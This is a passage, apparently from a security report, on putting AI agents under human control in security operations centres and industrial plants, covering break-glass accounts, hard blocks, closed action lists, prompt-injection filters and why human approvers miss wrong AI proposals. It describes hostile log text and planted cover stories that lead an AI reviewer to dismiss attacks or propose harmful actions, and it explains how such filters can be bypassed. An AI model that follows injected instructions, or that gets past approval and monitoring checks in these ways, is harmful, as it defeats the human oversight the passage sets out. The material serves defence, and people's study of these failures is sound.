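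### When the exception becomes routine

Overrides can become part of ordinary work. Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital's electronic patient records and found overrides too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. Checking the logs for misuse wasn't feasible because they were so large and many of the reasons recorded for overrides were uninformative.

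Røstad later studied eight hospitals in central Norway. *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis on access to patient records, describes two kinds of override at these hospitals. Actualisation covered ordinary needs that the access rules had missed, and staff usually picked a reason from a list. Emergency access was the other kind, and such overrides typically require a written reason and a password. In one month, staff used actualisation 54,096 times, or for 17% of all record openings, and emergency access only 67 times. These figures put emergency access at about 0.02% of openings, although Hystad gives 0.07%.

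*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records through such overrides. This figure is much higher than 17% because it counts records instead of openings. If each opening has a 17% chance of being an override, a record that staff open four times has about a 53% chance of at least one.

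Some users also stop thinking about the reasons they give. In a project at Rikshospitalet in Oslo, which Hystad also summarises, actualisation accounted for about 15% of opened documents, and a third of the people who used it most didn't choose a reason deliberately. Of 17 frequent users interviewed, about half found the step irritating and the rest said people get used to it.

Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues studied break-glass access to reports containing genetic information at a Portuguese hospital (*Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*). Portuguese law restricts this information to certain specialists. From May 2009, anyone outside the authorised group who tried to open a report saw a warning about the law and had to give a reason before continuing. Of the 5,608 attempts these users made by the end of 2012, they continued in 3,071 (55%) and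 stopped in 2,537 (45%).

The warning probably prevented some unnecessary reading, but the 45% figure may overstate how much. In 93% of the abandoned attempts, users closed the browser, and some may have reopened it and tried again. The log also can't show how many users who abandoned an attempt needed the report.

The reasons people gave suggest the access list was wrong. People outside the authorised group made 91% of all attempts, and many who wrote their own reason said they were the patient's doctor and had ordered the test. One of the heaviest users chose "I belong or should belong to the authorised group" for all 131 accesses. Another wrote essentially the same sentence 124 times. If these claims were true, the hospital should have given those doctors normal access.

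A SOC has far fewer people and a narrower set of tasks than a hospital, so it shouldn't expect the same percentages, but frequent use of emergency access could easily have the same cause. If night analysts can't get normal permission to isolate servers, they will use the emergency account, and its alarm will soon mean very little. The Norwegian figures suggest that a separate route for ordinary exceptions may keep true emergency use rare. Just-in-time elevation can be that route. Repeatedly breaking the glass for the same reason is a sign that somebody needs a different role.

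### What review needs in order to deter misuse

Reviewers first need a manageable number of cases. Staff at Rikshospitalet looked up records more than a million times in October 2010. If 15% of those were overrides, checking each for one minute would take 2,500 hours. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* found in a simulation that a large hospital couldn't check every override, and that checking even a few percent would be a very large job. At half an hour each, one reviewer could check the 67 emergency accesses in a few days.

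Random checks deter little misuse when the sample is small. If reviewers check 1% of overrides, somebody who misuses access once has a 1% chance of being reviewed, and somebody who does it ten times has about a 10% chance. Software can choose better cases to review. Hystad describes a pilot in Oslo that scored about 7.3 million record lookups for unusual patterns. It gave 150 a particularly high score, and 29 went to department managers for follow-up. The pilot made the workload manageable, but those numbers don't measure how much misuse the software missed.

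Microsoft recommends an alert for every login to an emergency account and a review of every use. Reviewers decide whether the use was a drill, an emergency or misuse, and then check whether the person's actions fitted the purpose. Microsoft's example alert comes from a log search that runs at an interval the company chooses, so an hourly search could raise the alarm almost an hour late. The company should also send a copy of the logs somewhere the emergency account can't change them, since a Global Administrator may be able to switch off the monitoring.

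Reviewers also need to know who acted. Microsoft normally advises companies not to tie emergency accounts to an individual, and to store the credentials where several administrators can reach them. The log then shows only the account, so the company needs a separate record of who retrieved the credentials. Microsoft also allows individual emergency accounts, which make people more accountable and can be used remotely.

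A fixed rule that sends every use of break-glass access to a person avoids the risk that an AI reviewer could dismiss an attack. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested language models on alerts from a simulated company, where the attacks included approvals that came within seconds and insiders who used break-glass access when there was no incident. A model removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but also dismissed 31–44% of the attacks. It dismissed more when attackers wrote cover stories into fields they controlled, and the reason given for break-glass access is such a field. These figures cover many kinds of attack in a simulation, so the rate for break-glass access may differ.

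Review can also deter people from doing necessary work. In one of the Norwegian surveys that Hystad cites, 5.1% of 395 health workers said they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the log would show it. In another, 14.7% of 264 agreed that logging had stopped them in this way. An analyst who expects blame for any use of the emergency account might likewise leave the payroll server isolated until morning. Managers should make clear beforehand that they won't punish an honest mistake in an emergency.

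### When the login system is down

Break-glass access is needed most when normal logins fail, so it can't depend on the systems those logins use. Suppose administrators log in to Microsoft's cloud through the company's own servers, and somebody mistakenly approves the AI's proposal to isolate the domain controller. The isolation could then prevent them from logging in to the Defender console to release the controller.

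Just-in-time elevation can cause a lockout without any outage. Microsoft describes a company in which every top administrator must activate the role before using it and activation needs approval, but nobody has chosen approvers. Privileged Identity Management then relies on active top administrators to approve requests, but there are none, so nobody can activate the role.

Microsoft therefore recommends at least two emergency accounts with these properties:

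- They exist only in the cloud and don't depend on the company's own login servers.
- They hold the Global Administrator role permanently, so nobody has to activate it.
- They use a different login method from everyday administrator accounts, such as a physical security key instead of a phone app.
- No login policy that could block them applies to them.
- Their credentials don't expire, and the company keeps them in fireproof safes in separate places.

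These accounts bring back much of the exposure that temporary elevation removes. Two permanent Global Administrators hold the role for a combined 336 hours a week, compared with three hours for the administrator who activates it when necessary. The safe, the strong login method and the alarm protect these accounts in place of a time limit. That is reasonable for two accounts that nobody uses from day to day, but not for ten.

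A second account also helps less if both can fail for the same reason. An administrator who adds a new login policy and forgets to exempt the emergency accounts could block both. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns that a company that doesn't test its accounts may discover during a crisis that the credentials have expired, the accounts are disabled or the alerts don't work. Microsoft recommends a drill at least every 90 days and after staff changes. The person on duty at night should log in with the stored key and perform a harmless administrative task while a colleague checks that the alert arrives.

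Cloud accounts don't help if Entra is unavailable or the company has lost its internet connection. Microsoft advises keeping emergency access to the company's own systems separate from emergency access to the cloud, so that neither depends on the other. For the domain controller, the company needs a local administrator credential and a way to reach the machine directly. The SOC should also download Microsoft's release script before isolating the controller, in case it loses access to the Defender service.

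## Hard blocks and industrial control systems

With a hard block, the gate rejects the action outright, and neither an approval nor break-glass access can override it during an incident. Agent-Lock puts a hard block on isolating a domain controller.

A company can still change a hard block between incidents. According to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), engineers, safety reviewers, operators and maintenance staff should examine every change to a plant, including changes to security rules, before a manager authorises it. This process is slower than changing an office system, which is an advantage for hard blocks because nobody can rush a change through in the middle of the night.

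A hard block also applies only within its scope, so a rule that stops the SOC and its AI from disconnecting a plant controller doesn't stop the plant's own operators from unplugging it.

A hard block stops correct proposals as well as wrong ones. Suppose 90 of every 100 proposals to isolate a certain controller are right and each saves €100,000, while each wrong isolation wrecks equipment worth €10 million. Approvers accept all the right proposals and a quarter of the wrong ones, which is about the share of unsafe requests that people approved with the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Human confirmation then gains €9 million from the right isolations and loses an average of €25 million from the wrong ones. A hard block is better here, even though the AI is usually right. For a laptop, where a wrong isolation might cost €500, the same calculation strongly favours confirmation.

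### What isolation does to a controller

In operational technology (OT), a controller reads sensors and adjusts equipment many times a second. Operators in a control room watch the process on screens and change its settings. The production planning systems are a layer above the control room, and the office network is above those. The connections between these layers carry commands and measurements that the process may need to keep running.

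Suppose the manufacturing company's plant controller runs the pump that cools a furnace. The details in this table are invented.

| What crosses the network | After isolation |
|---|---|
| Temperature readings for the control room | Operators can no longer see how hot the furnace is |
| Operators' changes to the pump speed | The pump keeps its last speed, whatever the furnace needs |
| A signal from a second controller that the furnace door is shut | Depending on its program, the controller carries on with the last signal or stops the furnace |
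| Production orders from the office | Nothing changes until the current batch ends |

The same command could therefore leave a furnace running with nobody able to monitor it, or shut it down with a batch of metal inside. The SOC's console would show a successful isolation in both cases. Only someone who knows the controller's program can tell which would happen.

The criteria for deciding whether an action needs a person also favor more caution in a plant. Reconnecting the controller takes seconds, but it doesn't undo physical damage such as metal setting in the furnace. The blast radius includes people nearby, who don't appear on any map of computer services. The evidence is usually thinner too, because OT equipment keeps few logs. CISA notes that endpoint detection and response (EDR) software is difficult to run on devices below the level of the operators' screens and the workstations engineers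 use to program controllers. An AI would therefore often have to judge a controller by the traffic of the machines around it.

Investigation alone can cause an outage in an industrial plant. CISA warns that ordinary active scanning, in which software sends messages to a device to identify it, may knock old equipment offline. The Security Autonomy Matrix puts looking at data in its least dangerous class, but in a plant that classification is right only if the AI reads existing records and doesn't probe the equipment.

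### The plant controller at 02:20

Twenty minutes into the payroll incident, the AI finds that the suspicious service account has logged in to a Windows computer called ENG-07, which then connected to the furnace controller. It also finds an unusual login by an account called "operator". It proposes isolating ENG-07, isolating the controller and disabling the operator account.

A SOC analyst could easily approve all three. The shift supervisor in the control room knows that ENG-07 is a maintenance laptop that nobody needs tonight, that the furnace needs its controller for another three hours, and that everyone on the shift uses the operator account. Disabling that account could lock the whole shift out of the screens. Shared accounts are common enough in OT that CISA makes allowance for them.

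With a hard block on plant systems, the gate refuses all three proposals. Besides returning an error to the AI, it should send the evidence to an analyst, because there may be a real intruder. The analyst phones the control room, and the supervisor can then unplug ENG-07 by hand and leave the rest running.

The block needs to cover more than isolation, because stopping a program on a control-room screen or blocking the screen's network address can take away the operators' view just as effectively. A sensible list would forbid the SOC and its AI from isolating plant machines, stopping programs or quarantining files on them, disabling accounts that operators use, changing the plant's internal firewall rules, and running active scans.

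The company also has to identify the machines it needs to protect. Because an inventory may mislabel ENG-07, it's safer to block these actions on everything connected to the plant network and let operators name exceptions. If they forget to exempt a laptop, somebody has to walk over and unplug it, which is a much smaller problem than leaving a controller unprotected.

### Standards and official guidance

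Official documents mostly give advice about containment in a plant and leave the decision to each company. A company that wants a hard block has to impose it itself, unless a law, regulator or contract already does.

IEC 62443 is a widely used series of industrial security standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Part 3-3, *Industrial communication networks* (2013), contains the most useful general principle, which is that a security measure should never be able to knock out the functions a plant depends on, and emergency procedures count among these. IEC adds that office security measures, as companies often deploy them, can do exactly that.

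Each plant has to work out which functions are essential. A temporary loss of a non-essential function may be acceptable, and IEC suggests that engineering support could be non-essential at some sites. By this test, a security tool that can cut off the furnace controller is unacceptable, while one that can isolate ENG-07 might be acceptable. But the sentence uses "should", IEC describes its publications as recommendations, and the standard dates from 2013, long before anyone connected a language model to a response tool.

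Part 3-3 also covers approval, with requirements that depend on which of its four increasingly strict security levels applies. From level 3, a control system must let a supervisor override users' current permissions for a set time or sequence of events. At level 4, it must also support approval by two people for actions that could seriously affect the industrial process. The system must offer these features, but the plant decides when to use them. The supervisor override resembles break-glass access more than a hard block, and it applies to human users' permissions, so it doesn't justify letting an AI agent past a hard block. Two-person approval would suit a planned change to the furnace's temperature limit but would be dangerous for an emergency stop.

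CISA wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with the US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from six other countries. The document's firmest advice is that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can be unreliable and invent facts. "Safety" here means physical safety, so deciding whether to disconnect a furnace's cooling controller seems to count, although the advice doesn't mention isolation.

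The rest of CISA's guidance is milder. It advises companies to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, but not to forbid it. It also advises care with AI that influences control directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. CISA even lists autonomous defence of office and plant systems as an example of what runs on a company's business networks, without explaining what such a system may do. The guidance is voluntary.

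CISA's zero-trust guide, published in April 2026, gives the most useful guidance on containment. "Zero trust" means checking every request for access instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. CISA warns that cutting off OT systems can disrupt critical processes and may cause safety incidents. It says security teams "must collaborate with operators" to decide which functions can continue during isolation and for how long, though this is a recommendation, not a requirement.

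The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has its own guide to OT security, SP 800-82r3. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos et al., 2026) claims that the guide restricts automated containment to actions that operators have vetted, which would be close to a hard block on everything else. However, CISA lists the guide among "guidance and best practices", and a company should check the guide itself for that restriction before treating it as a rule.

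### Ways to enforce a block

The table ranks six ways a company can enforce a prohibition, from easiest to hardest to defeat.

| Method | Protection for the furnace | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Policy rule | The gate refuses listed actions on plant machines | Somebody edits the rule, or the inventory puts a machine on the wrong network |
| Closed action vocabulary | The agent has no "isolate" action to request | A permitted action has the same effect |
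| Absence of credentials | The gate's accounts have no rights on plant systems | The agent finds another login, or an administrator adds rights |
| One-way network link | Hardware lets data out of the plant and nothing in | There is another way in, such as a supplier's remote connection or a USB stick |
| Physical key switch | The controller refuses new programs until somebody turns a key | Somebody leaves the key in the programming position |
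| Independent safety system | Separate sensors and equipment shut the furnace down if it gets too hot | The equipment fails, or an attacker takes it over as well |

An administrator can undo a policy rule from anywhere with one edit, but someone has to walk to the furnace to turn a key. An instruction in the model's prompt would rank below all six because nothing enforces it.

The key switch and the safety system protect the process but not its network connection, so a locked controller still loses contact with the control room if somebody blocks its traffic elsewhere on the network. The safety system doesn't stop the AI from acting, but it limits the damage whether the cause is the AI, an intruder or a broken pump. A plant therefore needs it even if the other five work. It has to be separate from the ordinary controls, and CISA advises keeping the two on separate parts of the network. Attackers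 have targeted safety systems before, with the Trisis malware.

A one-way link, or data diode, suits a SOC particularly well. The plant sends its logs out for the AI to analyse, and no command can return over that link, even if someone approves it. CISA favours this pattern in both guides, and in the AI guidance it recommends pushing data out of the plant so that the AI system never has a standing connection into it. With this design, the SOC cannot contain an attack remotely, so the plant needs people who can act on a phone call.

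Security software can reopen the AI's route to plant machines without anyone noticing. Most EDR products stay connected to their vendor's servers, and a SOC may be able to isolate a machine through that connection. If ENG-07 runs the same product as the office laptops, the AI may be able to isolate it through the vendor's cloud, even though the plant's logs leave through a diode. For isolated plants, CISA recommends a staging server that downloads updates and passes them on, so that plant machines don't exchange data with the vendor directly. The company should also check that its response console doesn't list any plant machines.

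### How a closed vocabulary works

Koutidis and colleagues built a response system around the second method in the table. Three of the four researchers work for Clone Systems, a security company. In their system, the language model can't write commands. It can only choose from six intents:

- block an IP address
- stop a process
- quarantine a file
- delete a file
- disable a user
- run a custom script from a template that the company has prepared

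The model adds an argument, such as an address or a filename. The central management software then checks that the intent is on the list and that the argument has the right format. If both checks pass, it inserts the argument into a prewritten command for Windows, Linux or macOS. Finally, the system scans the finished command for forbidden programs and for special characters that could add a second command. If hostile text in a log causes the model to request a block on "203.0.113.9; delete everything", the request fails because that isn't an IP address.

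These checks stop an attacker from writing commands through the model, which is an improvement over giving an agent a command line. But they don't establish that the target is sensible. For example, the address of the furnace's control-room screen has a valid format. If the AI blocked that address on the computer that relays the controller's readings, the operators would lose their view of the furnace, even though "isolate" isn't on the list. The custom script's safety also depends on the templates behind it.

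For a plant, the company would need to restrict the arguments as well. It could allow the AI to block only addresses outside the company, and remove the options to stop processes, delete files and disable users on plant machines. The closed vocabulary would then limit the actions, and the policy rule would limit the targets.

### Filtering hostile text

Koutidis and colleagues also placed a filter between the SOC's software and the model, using the open-source tool NeMo Guardrails. Before the main model reads a log, another call to a language model checks whether the text only describes an attack or contains instructions to the AI. If it contains instructions, the main model never receives it. A third call checks the answer for personal data and details of the company's network.

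The researchers tested the filter on 200 hostile inputs and 1,000 ordinary log lines. For the hostile inputs, they embedded 150 harmful requests from three public collections in realistic logs, then made another 50 by disguising some of them, for example by encoding the text or swapping in lookalike letters.

| Measure | Model alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile inputs detected (recall) | 25.0% | 94.5% |
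| Ordinary log lines wrongly flagged | 0% | 0.1% |
| Median time per request | 0.31 s | 14.14 s |

The improvement is large, but the 25% measures only how many hostile inputs the model recognised when asked to classify them. The inputs it missed would not necessarily have led it to propose a harmful action. Also, the collections consist of attempts to make a chatbot produce harmful content, which may look quite different from a log entry designed to get a server isolated.

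Ten of the eleven inputs that got past the filter came from one collection, HarmBench, where the filter missed one in five of the undisguised requests. An attacker who found a style that works could keep using it. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is about 49%. A company therefore shouldn't rely on the filter to protect a furnace.

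An attacker could also use the filter to make the AI miss an alert, by adding an obvious instruction to the log so that the filter keeps the text from the main model. The SOC should send every blocked input to an analyst, since text written to instruct an AI is itself a sign of an attack.

With the filter, a request that passes every check needs three model calls in a row, each taking far longer than the 0.31 seconds the model needed alone. A fourteen-second delay matters little if a person then spends several minutes on the decision, but the researchers rule out the filter for anything that has to happen immediately. Putting a small, fast model in front of it cut the median delay to 0.18 seconds, but recall fell to 58.0%. A simple program that looks for disguised text raised recall slightly, to 95.0%, and barely changed the delay.

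### The red-team exercise

Koutidis and colleagues fed their system 54 alerts from a red-team exercise, in which testers imitated attackers by guessing passwords, running a program that gives an intruder remote control, and misusing a valid account. The system proposed 41 actions.

| Attack | Proposals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 36 blocks of the attacker's address | Correct action and target |
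| Remote-control program | 1 request to stop a process | Correct action, wrong target |
| Misuse of a valid account | 4 blocks of the attacker's address | Disabling the account was the expected action |

Koutidis and colleagues conclude that the system kept both kinds of mistake contained. But they had set it to require manual approval for everything, and all 41 proposals were still awaiting approval when the exercise ended. They say the argument check would have rejected the wrong target because it wasn't a valid process number, but no proposal reached the point where that check was the only protection.

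The closed vocabulary limited how much harm the other mistake could do, but it wouldn't have prevented the mistake. "Block an IP address" is on the list, so with automatic execution the system would have blocked the address four times and left the stolen account working. The intruder could then have logged in from another address.

The researchers present the design as suitable for critical infrastructure, but this is untested. They used data from ordinary computers and web services, with no industrial protocols, controllers or field equipment, and they describe the fit as architectural only, so the exercise doesn't show whether the six actions are safe on a furnace's network. They also argue that IEC 62443 already prescribes a restricted set of responses like theirs. Under the principle in part 3-3, which concerns results, security measures shouldn't be able to cause the loss of essential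 functions. A closed list of responses could help meet this principle, but a list that lets the AI block the control-room screen would violate it.

### When the attacker is already in the plant

A hard block can help an attacker because the defenders' fastest tools can't act against an intruder who reaches the plant network. An intruder who knows this might go there deliberately, and the plant network is where an intruder could do the most physical damage.

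The main reply is that the block stops the SOC and its AI from acting remotely, while the people who run the plant can still act. CISA advises companies to write isolation procedures in advance that specify when and where to disconnect systems and who has the authority to do it. It recommends reviewing response plans every quarter and testing them at least once a year. For the furnace controller, the procedure might run as follows:

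1. The SOC phones the shift supervisor and describes the evidence.
2. An operator goes to the control panel beside the furnace and confirms that its readings work.
3. The supervisor decides whether to finish the batch or cool the furnace first.
4. A technician unplugs the controller from the network.
5. Operators run the pump from the panel until engineers have checked the controller's program.

A rehearsal can reveal problems that a paper review would probably miss, such as a broken panel display or a night shift that has never used the panel. It also gives the company a realistic figure for how long isolation takes.

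The second reply is to contain the attack at the boundary between the office and plant networks. The intruder in the example came from the office through ENG-07. Cutting the connection between the two networks would end the intruder's remote control, provided they had no other route, and leave the controller connected to its operators. IEC's distinction supports this approach, because the plant may be able to do without office services for a while but not without the control room.

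This works only if the plant can run without the office network. CISA recommends designing each part of the plant network to run on its own, and keeping the plant's login system separate from the office's. If operators log in through the office domain controller, cutting the connection to the office could lock them out. In the example, production orders arrive from the office once per shift, so the plant could work normally for up to eight hours. The company should test this before an incident and agree on the limit with the operators.

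The boundary is also a better place for human confirmation than the controller. The AI could propose cutting the connection there, and the shift supervisor could approve it, because the effects are known and someone has rehearsed the procedure. If the SOC receives plant logs over an ordinary two-way connection across the boundary, the cut also stops the logs. A separate one-way link would let the SOC keep receiving them.

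Boundary containment doesn't stop malware that already has its instructions, or an intruder who uses a supplier's remote connection. Plant staff may then have to choose between continuing and shutting down. CISA gives an example of each. If an attacker has compromised the safety system's network, shutting down early can turn a possible safety incident into a financial loss. If the compromised machine is an engineering workstation that is already disconnected, the plant may reasonably keep running. A SOC's AI shouldn't make either decision, and a hard block on the AI shouldn't interfere with the operators' emergency stop.

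These replies are weakest at sites without staff, such as a remote pumping station at night, where a technician may need two hours to arrive and unplug anything. A hard block on remote isolation would give an intruder those two hours. Engineers could instead design the station to keep pumping safely when it loses its network connection, and test that it does. The company could then replace the hard block with a requirement for approval from the operator who monitors the station remotely.

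## Whether approvers catch wrong proposals

An operator's approval protects an unstaffed pumping station only if the operator refuses when the AI is wrong. The same goes for the analyst who approves isolating a payroll server. The argument for human confirmation therefore needs four things to be true of the approver:

- They know something relevant that the AI doesn't.
- They have time to use that knowledge.
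- They look at the evidence as well as the AI's conclusion.
- They are willing to refuse.

An approver stops a wrong proposal only if all four conditions hold. As an invented example, suppose 80% of wrong proposals reach someone who knows the deciding fact. That person has enough time in 90% of those cases, looks at the evidence in 90% of the cases where there is time, and refuses in 90% of the cases where the evidence reveals the mistake. The approver then stops 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 58%, of wrong proposals. About four in ten still get through, even though each step works fairly well.

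### Automation bias before language models

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, and researchers studied it long before language models. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies their ideas to language models that rely on security software, distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine didn't flag. An analyst who isolates a healthy server because the AI proposed it makes an error of commission. Human confirmation is supposed to prevent such errors, but it does little to prevent errors of omission.

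*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives examples of how people in several professions respond to automated advice. In a 1999 aviation experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when they had the automation. A 2020 study found that dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. But trust can also fade, as it did among judges in Kentucky who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool and later drifted back.

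The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, but that its size and duration seem to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A SOC therefore can't assume that an error rate from medicine or aviation applies to it.

### Knowledge that the AI lacks

Analysts who guard their own company's network often know things the AI doesn't, such as which night-time transfers are backups. Analysts in managed SOCs, which defend other companies' networks, have less of this advantage and may know no more about a client's payroll schedule than the AI does. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners in 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, and 10 of them worked in managed SOCs.

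Analysts can also lack technical knowledge and turn to an AI for it. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 45 volunteer analysts at eSentire, which monitors its customers' networks. Between May 2023 and March 2024, the analysts sent 3,090 answerable queries to GPT-4. The model had no access to the internet or the SOC's systems, and the analysts could use it as they liked, except with confidential data. In about 31% of the queries, they asked about commands, usually what one did, and in 22% they asked the model to write or improve text. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%.

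Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to interpret evidence and made the decisions themselves. This is encouraging, but the study didn't measure whether those decisions were right. GPT-4's answers about commands also often pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps, so an analyst who asked only what a command did could still get something close to a verdict. Nobody in the study had to approve or refuse an action that an AI had proposed.

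Approvals could become weaker if analysts habitually ask a language model for explanations. An analyst who can't read the command cited in a proposal and asks a model what it does is only comparing one model's interpretation with another's, and both models may make the same mistake.

### Time to use it

Suppose the manufacturing company's AI makes 200 proposals a day, of which 2% are wrong, and approvers catch 60% of the wrong ones. Approvers then refuse an average of 2.4 of the four wrong proposals each day, and the other 1.6 still run. At three minutes each, the reviews take ten hours a day, which is longer than one analyst's shift.

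Three minutes may be about right. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a Microsoft experiment in which security analysts sorted queues of 25 suspicious emails. They seem to have taken 50 to 57 minutes per queue, or about two minutes per email. (The paper labels the times as seconds, but only minutes are plausible.) Deciding whether to isolate a server should take longer than judging an email, especially if somebody has to phone the owner.

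If the company can spare only four hours a day for approvals, each proposal gets 72 seconds. Proposals also arrive in bursts, since one attack can affect many machines. Forty proposals in an hour would need two hours of review, so either the queue grows or the analyst speeds up.

In interviews by Thurner and colleagues, a majority of practitioners wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This makes sense for detection, where a missed attack can be disastrous, but it gives approvers more wrong proposals to catch. If the share of wrong proposals rose from 2% to 5%, ten of 200 daily proposals would be wrong, and approvers who still caught 60% of them would let four through.

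### What an approval rate can show

The most widely quoted evidence of careless approval comes from coding agents. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked users before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

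A high approval rate alone doesn't show that anybody was careless, because most requests may deserve approval. In the example with 200 proposals, a perfect approver would approve 98%, and somebody who never looked would approve 100%. Two approvers with the same rate can also catch very different numbers of wrong proposals. Suppose each refuses six proposals a day, for an approval rate of 97%. One refuses all four wrong proposals and two good ones. The other refuses six at random and catches a wrong one about once every eight days.

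Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. People may read plans more carefully. But they can also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

Measuring attention requires knowing which requests are wrong. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

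The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Their refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with habituation, in which people respond less to a warning the more often they see it. It may also be partly because the testers who reached 50 requests differed from those who didn't.

A SOC's approvers would probably do better than these testers, who had little to lose because they were working in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the result, because it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic filter. Still, the testers missed commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous, and a proposal to isolate a payroll server unnecessarily looks much more reasonable than those commands.

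Other experiments found people more attentive. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed an agent's actions step by step approved 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond its task, or 40%. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues on approval screens, people approved between 24% and 55% of unsafe requests. Half of the requests in that experiment were unsafe, whereas Anthropic planted one per session. Rare mistakes are probably easier to miss, but the tasks also differed, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

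### Looking at the evidence

Approvers can read everything on the screen without checking whether it is correct. Many practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that they wanted an AI to show its reasoning and sources. Others doubted that this would help, because a model can produce a persuasive argument for a wrong answer and cite unreliable sources. Earlier research partly supports both groups. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely on an AI too much, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

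Rajhans (2026) tested this in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background. Each person sorted 16 simulated alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false alarms. An AI recommended an answer for each alert, with one of four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time |
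|---|---|---|
| A bar showing the AI's confidence | 65% | 18.4 s |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 s |
| A statement of what would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 s |
| The confidence bar, with reasoning on request | 82% | 19.1 s |

People processed the alerts fastest when they had written reasoning, which novices sometimes accepted uncritically. The difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, doesn't report separate results for wrong recommendations. The better explanations may therefore have helped people accept good advice without helping them reject bad advice.

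Even so, having the AI state what would change its recommendation seems promising for approvals, because it gives the approver a specific fact to check. For the payroll server, the AI might write, "If this transfer were a scheduled backup, isolation would be unnecessary." The approver can then ask the person who runs the payroll system whether it was.

An approver who reads only a summary, and not the original records, cannot notice what the summary leaves out. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written entirely by an AI often omitted critical details or got facts wrong.

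### Willingness to refuse

The best direct evidence on how security analysts respond to wrong AI advice comes from the Microsoft experiment. Bono randomly divided 167 external analysts into three groups. One group of 52 sorted the emails without AI. Another 56 saw the AI's verdict on each email and could read a short justification. The remaining 59 received their emails in an order based on the AI's verdicts, but didn't know that an AI was involved.

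The AI had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict and replacing its justification with a plausible one for the new verdict. Each queue contained one harmless email that the AI called malicious and one malicious email that it called harmless. The analysts who saw the verdicts also knew that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

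| Planted mistake | Wrong answers with the AI's verdict | Wrong answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI calls a harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% |
| AI calls a malicious email harmless | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw the AI wrongly report no threat missed the attack far more often than analysts who worked alone. When the AI wrongly called an email malicious, the two groups differed by only six percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Bono concludes that analysts did not simply accept the AI's "malicious" verdicts.

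For response actions, the harmless emails matter more, because wrongful containment usually begins when an AI mistakes something harmless for an attack. The result for these emails offers limited reassurance because each analyst saw only one. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 13 percentage points fewer wrong answers with the AI to 25 points more. Analysts also got about half of these emails wrong without AI, so a person can fail to catch an AI's mistake by making the same one independently, without any automation bias.

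Bono's scoring also encouraged analysts to call emails malicious. They earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one point for recognising a harmless one, so answering "malicious" gave a higher expected score whenever the chance of an attack was above 20%. This reflects the serious harm a missed phishing email can cause. Isolating a payroll server just before a pay run has different consequences, and analysts might demand more evidence for it.

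Approvers can also be discouraged from refusing. Suppose approvers in the company with 200 daily proposals refuse 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the good ones. They then refuse about 12 proposals a day, and nearly 10 of those are good. An analyst who keeps hearing that their refusals delayed a necessary isolation will probably refuse less often, even though their other refusals prevented real harm.

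Blame also affects what analysts approve. One security chief asked Thurner and colleagues who would be responsible for an AI's mistake: the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor. If the company blames analysts for attacks that spread but never for unnecessary isolations, approving every proposal is safest for them personally. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also warns that attackers may deliberately tire or mislead approvers.

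### How practitioners explain over-reliance

Thurner and colleagues asked practitioners to rate five risks of using language models in a SOC: hallucination, bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and over-reliance. Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost all the interviews. A few practitioners admitted that they didn't always check a model's output themselves.

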